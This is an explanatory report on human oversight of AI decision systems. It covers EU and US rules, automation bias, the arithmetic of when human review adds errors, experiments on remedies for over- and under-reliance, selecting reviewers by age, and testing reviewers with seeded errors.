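The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to keep in mind that people may trust the output too much or follow it without thinking, a tendency the article calls automation bias. The article has no matching clause about rejecting correct output.

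Knowing that an aid can fail may not do much to stop people from following its wrong advice. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew this about their aid and still followed most of its wrong directives.

The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems in general to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

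None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than they had expected. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff, so employers who previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

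The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Lawmakers excluded defence because they considered public international law a more suitable framework for it (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). Article 14 would therefore not apply to a European army's version of Lavender or Maven.

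In the United States, the main rule for weapons is DOD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. According to Military Times, it requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the people who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. "Appropriate levels" is a flexible standard that can allow weapons to fire without a person approving each shot.

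On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A veteran of Pentagon policy reviews told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but not for an overhaul. The deadline fell on 3 September, but Military Times still cited the 2023 version in its coverage of a congressional hearing on 16 September.

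The update could matter for decision-support systems. CSIS argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, and wants the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs force. Even that definition would cover only software that can act without further human intervention. It would exclude a program that recommends a target and waits for an officer's approval, even if the officer approved every recommendation.

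Kahn and colleagues quote two international texts that deal directly with automation bias. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand the systems well enough to make judgements suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A May 2025 text from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The declaration isn't legally binding, and the UN text is a draft.

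Articles 14 and 26 do not mention the overseer's age, and neither do the passages on automation bias in the declaration and the UN draft. The Pentagon's description of its directive refers to commanders and operators only by their role. This fits the evidence, which gives little reason to choose reviewers by age. Article 26's requirement for competence is more relevant, but a competent reviewer can still wrongly override the AI too often.

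### When a check adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system makes a mistake in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer accepts a share *m* of its wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides a share *o* of its correct ones. If every mistake the reviewer rejects ends in the right decision, the errors that remain are the system's accepted mistakes and the reviewer's own wrong overrides:

$$\text{final error rate} = em + (1 - e)o$$

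The table shows what would happen in 10,000 cases if a system were wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer accepted 18% of its wrong advice. That 18% is about the rate estimated for the young civilians in the West Point comparison.

| | No check | Reviewer overrides 5% of correct advice | Reviewer overrides 1% of correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's mistakes that get through | 500 | 90 | 90 |
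| Mistakes the reviewer adds | 0 | 475 | 95 |
| Total errors | 500 | 565 | 185 |
| Final error rate | 5% | 5.65% | 1.85% |

The reviewer catches 82% of the system's mistakes in both of the right-hand columns. But when the reviewer also wrongly overrides 5% of correct recommendations, the organisation would make fewer errors without the check. The system gives 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the reviewer has far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

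To find the break-even point, set the final error rate equal to the system's own error rate and solve for *o*:

$$em + (1 - e)o = e \quad\Rightarrow\quad o = \frac{e(1 - m)}{1 - e} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.82}{0.95} \approx 4.3\%$$

If this reviewer wrongly overrides more than about 4.3% of correct recommendations, the check increases errors. A check reduces errors only when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. An organisation can estimate that share by following up a sample of overrides, without knowing how often the system is wrong.

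The limit gets stricter as systems improve.

| System's error rate | Break-even *o* if the reviewer accepts 18% of wrong advice | Break-even *o* if the reviewer accepts 50% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

A system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches 82% of its mistakes. The review then reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than about one in every 1,200 correct recommendations, and few people are that consistent at anything they do all day.

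Real figures for both kinds of mistake are rare, but Skitka's experiment allows a rough estimate. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students who used it made mistakes on a little over six of the other 12 events and about five of the 88, though some of those five were probably slips rather than decisions to overrule the aid. They got about 89 events right, one more than if they had always followed the aid.

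The formula optimistically assumes that reviewers correct every mistake they reject. This is true for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but often not for other kinds of questions. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, most of those who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer failed to find the right one. If the more careful reviewer in the example corrected only half of the mistakes they rejected, the final error rate would be 3.9% instead of 1.85%.

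### Some errors are worse than others

The formula also counts every error equally, which can be badly misleading when lives are at stake. The reviewer who overrides 5% of correct advice prevents 410 errors but causes 475. If wrongly approving a recommendation does at least 1.2 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, this check is worth having despite the extra errors. A check on a target list like Lavender's could be worth having even if it led to many unnecessary rejections, because nobody can undo a wrong strike.

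When a Patriot crew faces a real ballistic missile, rejecting correct advice is a worse error than accepting wrong advice. A single rule about human approval can't suit both this case and one where accepting wrong advice is the worse error.

The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches involves the same trade-off. Suppose two reviewers each have the error rates in the middle column of the table above, judge independently, and must both agree before anyone acts. Out of 10,000 matches, they would let through 16 wrong ones, compared with 90 for a single reviewer, but would block 926 correct ones, compared with 475. That is probably worth it if a wrong match leads to a wrongful arrest. But assuming independence is optimistic, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake.

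### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

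When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as reviewing AI recommendations.

These results are now mostly outdated as a measure of AI, because the experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023 and few used anything like a current language model. If newer systems outperform people at more tasks, adding a human check will tend to make decisions worse in more cases, unless people also get better at knowing when to defer.

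A later experiment suggests that skilled professionals haven't solved this problem. In Küper's 2025 study, German dermatologists had the final say. If their decisions are treated as a check on the AI, they prevented 487 errors and added 1,245, so only 28% of their overrides were right. The AI alone would have done better on these images.

The study shows that a hospital can't assume its doctors will improve an AI's decisions just because they are experts. It doesn't mean a clinic should let the AI decide, because the doctors in the study were judging photographs. A dermatologist with a patient in the room can also feel the lesion, ask how long it has been there and look at the rest of the skin.

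### Can a human check excuse a bad system?

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than having none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared what the policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. The policies still reassure the public, so governments can adopt flawed or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who had the final say.

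Green instead proposes that institutions justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

This argument depends on what would happen without the human check. If an agency would use the same algorithm anyway, a weak check may be better than none. But if the promise of a check is what makes the algorithm acceptable, the fair comparison is with the decisions people made before the agency adopted it. Suppose caseworkers used to make mistakes in 4% of cases. Their agency could hardly justify replacing them with a system that is wrong 5% of the time, but it might get approval for the same system with a human check. Everyone involved could then say that a person had made each decision, but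 with the reviewer who overrides 5% of correct advice, the error rate would rise from 4% to 5.65%.

A requirement for a human check may be easy to meet, as one US civilian policy shows. Department of Homeland Security staff may not rely solely on AI output to arrest or search someone or to deny them government benefits, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. An officer who glances at an AI's match before approving an arrest could claim to have met that standard. The department also requires human oversight when AI is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. However, its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the policy, including the prohibitions, if the exception is lawful and the reasons are recorded.

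Writers on military AI have reached similar conclusions without sharing Green's suspicion of the technology. Balis and O’Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argue that more human oversight won't prevent accidental misuse, let alone deliberate misuse. They want armed forces to change their training, careers and headquarters so that commanders understand AI well enough to challenge it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, says that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add to the burden on people already under stress. But she is more hopeful than Green, because armed forces control how their people train and can test systems and users together.

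A human check cannot correct a bad rule if the reviewer only applies the same rule carefully. At the September hearing, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn gave the example of a system that treats people with certain demographic traits as lawful targets. An officer who checks that a man has those traits will confirm the system's answer, and the check will appear to have worked.

### Who takes the blame?

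In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish described the person at the end of such a system as a "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains that a person in a complex automated system may end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the machine and its owners.

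The operator closest to a failure doesn't always take all the blame. In the case of the 2003 Patriot failures, the Defense Science Board did not fault the crew alone, but also the system's design and procedures. However, a board needs time and access to reach such a conclusion, while the person who pressed the button can be named immediately.

Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Their experience may help them spot faults. But if AI doubles the number of changes and there are no more senior engineers to review them, they have half as much time for each change and are still answerable for all of them.

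What an organisation punishes can also affect the two rates in the formula, because reviewers fear blame. Reviewers who expect blame only for overruling the system will accept more of its mistakes. Doctors may do this when a prescribing tool flags those who ignore its scores. If reviewers expect blame only for approving a mistake, they will override more correct advice.

### What an error rate leaves out

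Defenders of human checks can accept this arithmetic and still object that catching errors is only part of the person's role. People can also notice facts the system never received, answer for the decision and stop the system.

The September hearing opened with an example of someone noticing such a fact. In 2004, Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system that had learned to recognise gunfire might have classified the car as a threat, and testing its accuracy on images of armed men would not have revealed the information it lacked.

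Ellison could see the man's face, though. An officer who approves targets from a list has only what the software displays, and so can't add context. This argument supports putting people where they have information the machine lacks, but gives much less support to an approval step at a desk.

Accountability is a stronger reply to Green than it first appears. Someone who has lost a benefit or a relative needs a person or institution that can explain the decision and put it right, and an algorithm can't do either. Kahn argues that armed forces will assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems as they do when ships run aground. This is fair only if the responsible person had real power over the outcome. Mysyshyn told Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge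 the recommendation. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring authority and support as well as training. An organisation that gave its reviewers 20 seconds per case would struggle to show that it had provided all three.

The argument for being able to stop a system is the easiest to quantify. The reviewer in the earlier example raises the error rate from 5% to 5.65%. If a faulty update made the system wrong in 40% of cases and the reviewer's own rates stayed the same, the final error rate would be 0.40 × 18% + 0.60 × 5% = 10.2%, so the check would prevent about three-quarters of the errors. Over a year, the check would prevent as many errors as it added if the system spent about eight days in that condition, even if nobody switched it off. The benefit would come sooner if the reviewer noticed the change and stopped the system on the first morning.

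People who have watched a system work for months may be slow to notice when it fails, so the rate at which they catch errors probably wouldn't stay the same. In an experiment at Volvo that The Straits Times describes, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, even though they could have intervened.

A person can also stop a system without having to approve each of its actions. Kahn describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck safely, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. In its flight manual, the Navy tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. The Navy can give that instruction because it knows the computer flies a launch better than the pilot. An organisation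 that has never measured its reviewers' wrong overrides doesn't know whether its reviewers or its system make better decisions.

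## What reduces over-reliance without causing under-reliance?

Few remedies have reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments. The most promising ones make individual recommendations easier to check, or tell people afterwards whether they were right. Many others make people accept less advice overall, so people catch more of the AI's mistakes but also reject more of its correct answers.

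If the AI is usually right, getting people to override it more often can add more wrong overrides than correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* therefore treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who must give their own answer first can't simply adopt the AI's. Researchers call this kind of requirement a cognitive forcing function. In an influential 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose substitute ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Others saw it straight away with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty.

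*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that the obstacles reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong, and that people did about as well with them as with the explanations when it was right. But participants preferred the simpler designs, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most from the obstacles. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people tend to find the most effective obstacles frustrating.

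Later studies support the idea that early advice has more influence, but not that people should always decide first. When Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a defendant's guilt, those who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists and cardiologists were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's answer first than when they decided first, although wrong answers misled them more. Doctors who decided first sometimes clung to their original diagnosis.

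*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI summaries of user reviews. The summaries had the most influence when people saw them first, and often changed nobody's opinion when people had already read the reviews. Reading the reviews first therefore protects people against a misleading summary but also makes an accurate one less useful. The German dermatologists in Küper's study also decided before seeing the AI's advice, and they rejected 90% of the corrections they needed. Küper didn't test the opposite order, so the order may not be the cause.

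Cognitive forcing can also fail to reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three cognitive forcing methods did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Having reviewers decide before they see the advice seems most useful when accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice. It also gives an organisation a record of what each reviewer initially thought.

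### Explanations that people can check

An explanation helps if it makes a wrong answer easier to recognise. If someone shows you a route through a maze, you can check whether it crosses a wall much more quickly than you could find a route yourself. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in five maze-task studies with 731 participants. *AI Watchdog* reports that the explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

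Other explanations only make an answer sound more plausible. A chatbot that wrongly diagnoses bronchitis can list the symptoms that fit and leave out the one that doesn't. A reader without medical knowledge may find this as convincing as the explanation for a correct diagnosis.

An invented example shows the difference. An AI is right 80% of the time, and people find its explanations convincing for 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The probability that an answer with a convincing explanation is right is

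$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 82\%$$

People have learned almost nothing from the explanation, although it may have made them much more confident. If they could check the steps, and only 10% of wrong answers passed the check, the same calculation would give a 97% chance that an answer that passed was right.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of a mammogram that influenced the AI. Romeo and Conti report that the heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged radiologists to diagnose disease that wasn't there, probably because they concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

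Adding detail can also increase acceptance without improving judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared increasingly detailed interfaces for an AI that was right about 75% of the time. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% with the simplest interface to 77.4% with the most detailed, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. Because most advice was correct, the share of trials in which people correctly accepted or rejected it rose from about 62% to 67%, still below the roughly 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

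In *From Text to Trust* (2025), which tested predictions of income and reoffending, written analysis from a language model made no significant difference to over-reliance or under-reliance. Links to sources look more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect answers, while sources encouraged them to rely on correct answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. A source lets people check the AI's answer against something other than its own explanation. An AI that draws on an outdated target list would need to show where each entry came from and how old it was, because a fluent summary of the list would repeat its errors.

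### Explanations at the right moment

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether explanations work better when people see them only at certain times. Each participant made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered a question, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants answered school science questions, and others were doctors making diagnoses from written symptoms.

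When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. The researchers therefore gave participants reasons to believe the AI when their trust was low, and reasons it might be wrong when their trust was high.

Across the experiments, showing people reasons for the AI's advice when their trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, and showing them reasons against it when their trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Both made people's final decisions more accurate, and using both in the same session gave the best overall results. Showing supporting reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate overall.

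Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw a supporting explanation. In a separate test with science questions, a 10-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, even without an explanation. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low, but it appeared before the advice, so participants had no extra time to consider the answer.

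Each version of the experiment had only 20 doctors or 30 other participants. The method also depends on knowing how much a person trusts the AI at that moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from how people behaved, but couldn't do it accurately enough. Asking people to rate their trust after every case may be practical in a 30-question study but would become tiresome in a job with hundreds of cases.

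Jovchevski and colleagues propose related tools, including "reflection machines", which prompt operators to examine their reasoning, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt a recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest that the timing of these doubts matters.

### Displayed confidence and warnings

Reviewers can use confidence scores to decide which recommendations to check first, provided that the AI is wrong more often when its score is low. If its best and worst answers both score 95%, the scores don't help reviewers choose.

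*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. Each of 400 online workers answered two logic questions from the US law-school admission test, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong.

One group saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice. A second saw highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third received an argument that only implied the answer, so they had to work it out. The table covers only cases in which the participant and the AI disagreed at first.

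| | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers clearly reduced over-reliance. They also appeared to increase under-reliance, but the increases could have been due to chance. The disclaimer was the only remedy with lower rates of both errors than ordinary advice, and the only one that significantly improved the balance between them.

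Participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time, so many of those who "followed wrong advice" replaced one wrong answer with another. None of the remedies significantly improved final accuracy.

Giving people wrong advice half the time also favours remedies that make them more sceptical. If the AI were right in nine out of ten disagreements and the rates in the table stayed the same, people would wrongly accept or reject its advice in 36 of 100 disagreements when the advice was ordinary and 31 when it came with the disclaimer. With highlighting the figure would be 47, so highlighting would do more harm than good.

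The disclaimer's success may not carry over to other tasks or last. It made no significant difference to the balance between the two errors when the same participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a warning that appears under every answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That is a strange reading, because the warning seems to have changed what people did, at least on the logic questions.

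The highlighting may have failed because it marked uncertain words rather than uncertain answers. A model can split probability between two synonyms in a correct answer, or assign high probability to every word of a wrong one.

People also treat agreement between two AI systems as a sign of confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. They switched to a correct answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one was right. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. A second AI is therefore a useful check only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first.

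### Practice, feedback and accountability

Seeing examples of an AI's mistakes may help people learn to recognise them. But Romeo and Conti report that participants in a study by Nourani and colleagues (2022) who saw a system's weaknesses first later underestimated what it could do. Practice with failures should therefore include plenty of cases in which the system was right, so that people learn to tell when it fails.

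Feedback after each decision looks promising, since over-reliance and under-reliance both fell when Shaw and Nave combined it with a reward for correct answers. But the feedback may have to be specific. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave 160 students feedback meant to correct their trust in a system that recommended how to manage uncrewed vehicles, and it did not help them recognise wrong advice.

A general course on AI may do less. In *Trust or Verify?*, a trial registered by Akhtar et al. (2025), doctors first learned what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports that 44 doctors completed 20 hours of training and then worked through six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Half of them received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The newsletter concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias.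 The trial can show that trained doctors still make these mistakes, but because all the doctors had taken the course, it can't show whether they would have made more without it.

Knowledge of the task may help more than knowledge of AI. Dikmen and Burns (2022) asked 40 students to evaluate loans with an AI's help, and those who also received information about lending relied less on its wrong predictions. Romeo and Conti don't report how the information affected reliance on correct predictions.

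Telling people they are responsible for the result seems to do little by itself. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people to choose job candidates using an AI dashboard. Participants checked the recommendations more thoroughly when the researchers told them the system could make mistakes, but emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect. Participants may have already assumed they were responsible, or may have had little reason to care about an imaginary vacancy.

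### More time or fewer cases

Extra time helps only if people use it to examine the case. Cao and colleagues (2023) separately varied how long 40 people could study a problem before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. People stayed closer to the suggestion when they had less time afterwards. More time beforehand led them to trust their own judgement more, which helps only if that judgement is good. The effects were weaker for spatial reasoning than for estimating quantities.

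These experiments changed the time available for each case, but not the number of cases a person reviewed in a shift. Most organisations have to change both. A reviewer with 400 minutes could spend one minute on each of 400 cases, or spend four minutes on each of the 100 that look riskiest and leave the rest unreviewed.

Suppose the reviewer catches 50% of errors when spending one minute per case and 80% when spending four. If the riskiest 100 cases contain 80% of the errors, reviewing only those cases for four minutes each would catch 64% of all errors, compared with 50% from checking every case for one minute. If they contain only 40% of the errors, it would catch 32%, and the quick check would be better. An organisation should therefore test whether its risk scores identify the errors before it lets any case skip review.

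### Interfaces that ask less of memory

None of the experiments on remedies described above reports whether a remedy worked better for older or younger people. The closest evidence comes from two experiments that included useful features and found no clear age difference. Leidheiser gave older participants extra time and kept the grid on the screen, and Vallance showed everyone the correct answer after each trial. Neither researcher tested older people with and without these features, so it isn't clear how much the features helped.

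If limited memory causes some over-reliance, an interface should keep on the screen whatever a person would otherwise have to remember. A medication system could show the prescribed dose next to the recommended one and point out any difference. It could also list its recent failures and how often it has been right in similar cases. When a person rejects its advice, it could offer other options so that they don't have to think of one while doing another task.

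An interface that makes people decide first should keep their answer and reasons visible when the advice appears. Otherwise they have to remember their own judgement while evaluating the machine's. Long explanations could add to this mental load. Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations of an AI's hiring recommendations increased people's mental load and made the information harder to process.

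Researchers could test the memory explanation by giving older and younger people the same advice, with the prescribed dose either visible or hidden. If memory is the problem, showing the dose should reduce over-reliance more among people with poorer working memory, and therefore more among older people on average. Hospitals can show the dose without waiting for the result, because doing so is useful at any age and costs very little.

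### Should organisations choose or train reviewers by age?

The experiments don't consistently favour either age group, so an organisation can't use them to choose reviewers by age. Even if the group averages did differ, age would be a poor guide to how well a particular person reviews AI advice.

Suppose younger reviewers catch an average of 80% of errors and older ones 77%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in each group. If catch rates follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen older reviewer would do better than a randomly chosen younger one about 44% of the time, and age group would explain only about 1% of the variation between reviewers. A test with 30 known errors would be a much better guide to skill, because roughly 80% of the variation in its scores would reflect real differences between reviewers and the rest would be chance.

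Professional experience is a better guide than age to who over-relies on AI, but it does not replace testing. Kücking and colleagues (2024) studied 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds with an AI system. Those with wound-care training were less likely to accept its wrong advice, while age made no significant difference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced radiology residents had less than a tenth of the odds of automation bias of less advanced residents, though only 20 residents took part.

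Experienced professionals can still over-rely on AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms. Wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Professionals can also under-rely on it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors were more likely than online workers to get a question wrong despite correct AI advice in three of the four versions that offered advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that a team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using AI, so a test of professional knowledge alone could select the wrong people to oversee AI.

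Choosing reviewers by age may also be illegal. The European Union's Employment Equality Directive forbids age discrimination in work and vocational training unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the treatment is appropriate and necessary. In the United States, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), a case about flight engineers, the Supreme Court held that an employer defending a safety-related age limit must show either that nearly everyone over the limit would be unable to do the job safely, or that assessing people individually is impossible or highly impractical. A small difference in average catch rates wouldn't meet the first condition, and a workable test of each reviewer would undermine the second.

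Armed forces have more freedom to select people by age, because the EU directive lets member states exempt them from its rules on age and the US law doesn't cover uniformed personnel. But age is still a poor predictor, even where selecting by it is legal.

An organisation could also test everyone and base training on each person's mistakes rather than their age. Someone who accepts wrong advice could practise checking the evidence, while someone who rejects correct advice could review cases where they wrongly overruled the system. A compulsory course for everyone over 50 would include many people who don't need it and leave out younger colleagues who do. Testing can still be unfair if it measures the wrong thing. For example, if the job allows five minutes for a case, a 30-second limit could make slower reviewers look worse than they are.

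### Running a seeded-error test

An organisation can measure each reviewer directly by seeding errors among the AI's recommendations. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The test also needs correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

In a hypothetical example, an organisation takes old cases with known answers and spreads them over several weeks. Thirty have wrong recommendations and 200 have correct ones.

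| | Cases | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 24 caught | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| Correct recommendations | 200 | 8 overridden | 4% | 2% to 8% |

The intervals show which true rates are reasonably compatible with the results. They come from the Wilson formula, which works better than the simplest method when there are few cases or the rate is close to 0% or 100%:

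$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the catch rate, $\hat p$ is 0.8 and $n$ is 30.

A test with only 30 errors can identify a reviewer who misses nearly everything, but it can't rank people with similar scores. A colleague who caught 20 of the 30 would have a catch rate of 67%, with an interval of about 49% to 81%. Many reviewers might differ by ten points or so, which could easily be luck. If the first reviewer caught 120 of 150 errors, their interval would narrow to between 73% and 86%.

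It is also hard to tell from this test whether a human check helps. If the system is wrong in 5% of real cases, the reviewer's test results imply a final error rate of 4.8%. But if they really override 2% of correct recommendations, the final rate would be about 2.9%, and if they override 8%, it would be about 8.6%. The organisation would need to test the reviewer on many more correct recommendations to find out which is closer to the truth. It can judge the check as a whole much sooner than it can judge each reviewer, because it can combine all their results.

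To learn whether the advice caused the six missed errors, the organisation could show other reviewers the same cases without recommendations. It could also test for omission errors by withholding an alert that the system should give.

Reviewers may suspect a test if an old case has an outdated form or refers to a patient who left the hospital months ago, and they may then check more carefully than usual. Even if they don't suspect a test, they may check more carefully because errors have become more common. In this example, 13% of the test cases contain errors, compared with 5% of real ones, so the organisation should mix the test cases with a much larger number of ordinary ones.

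The seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment found typos much more easily than conceptual errors. A manager who tested workers mainly with typos would get an encouraging result even if most of the system's real mistakes were conceptual. Testing with the system's own past mistakes is more realistic, but the organisation only knows about the mistakes that somebody noticed, and the hardest ones to find may still be recorded as correct decisions.

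Finally, organisations that seed errors must make sure nobody acts on them. A hospital has to remove a false prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, and an armed force should test target recommendations only in a simulation or on a system that can't pass an approval to a weapon. These restrictions make the test safer, but they also make it easier for officers to recognise, so officers who score well may check targets less carefully in a war.
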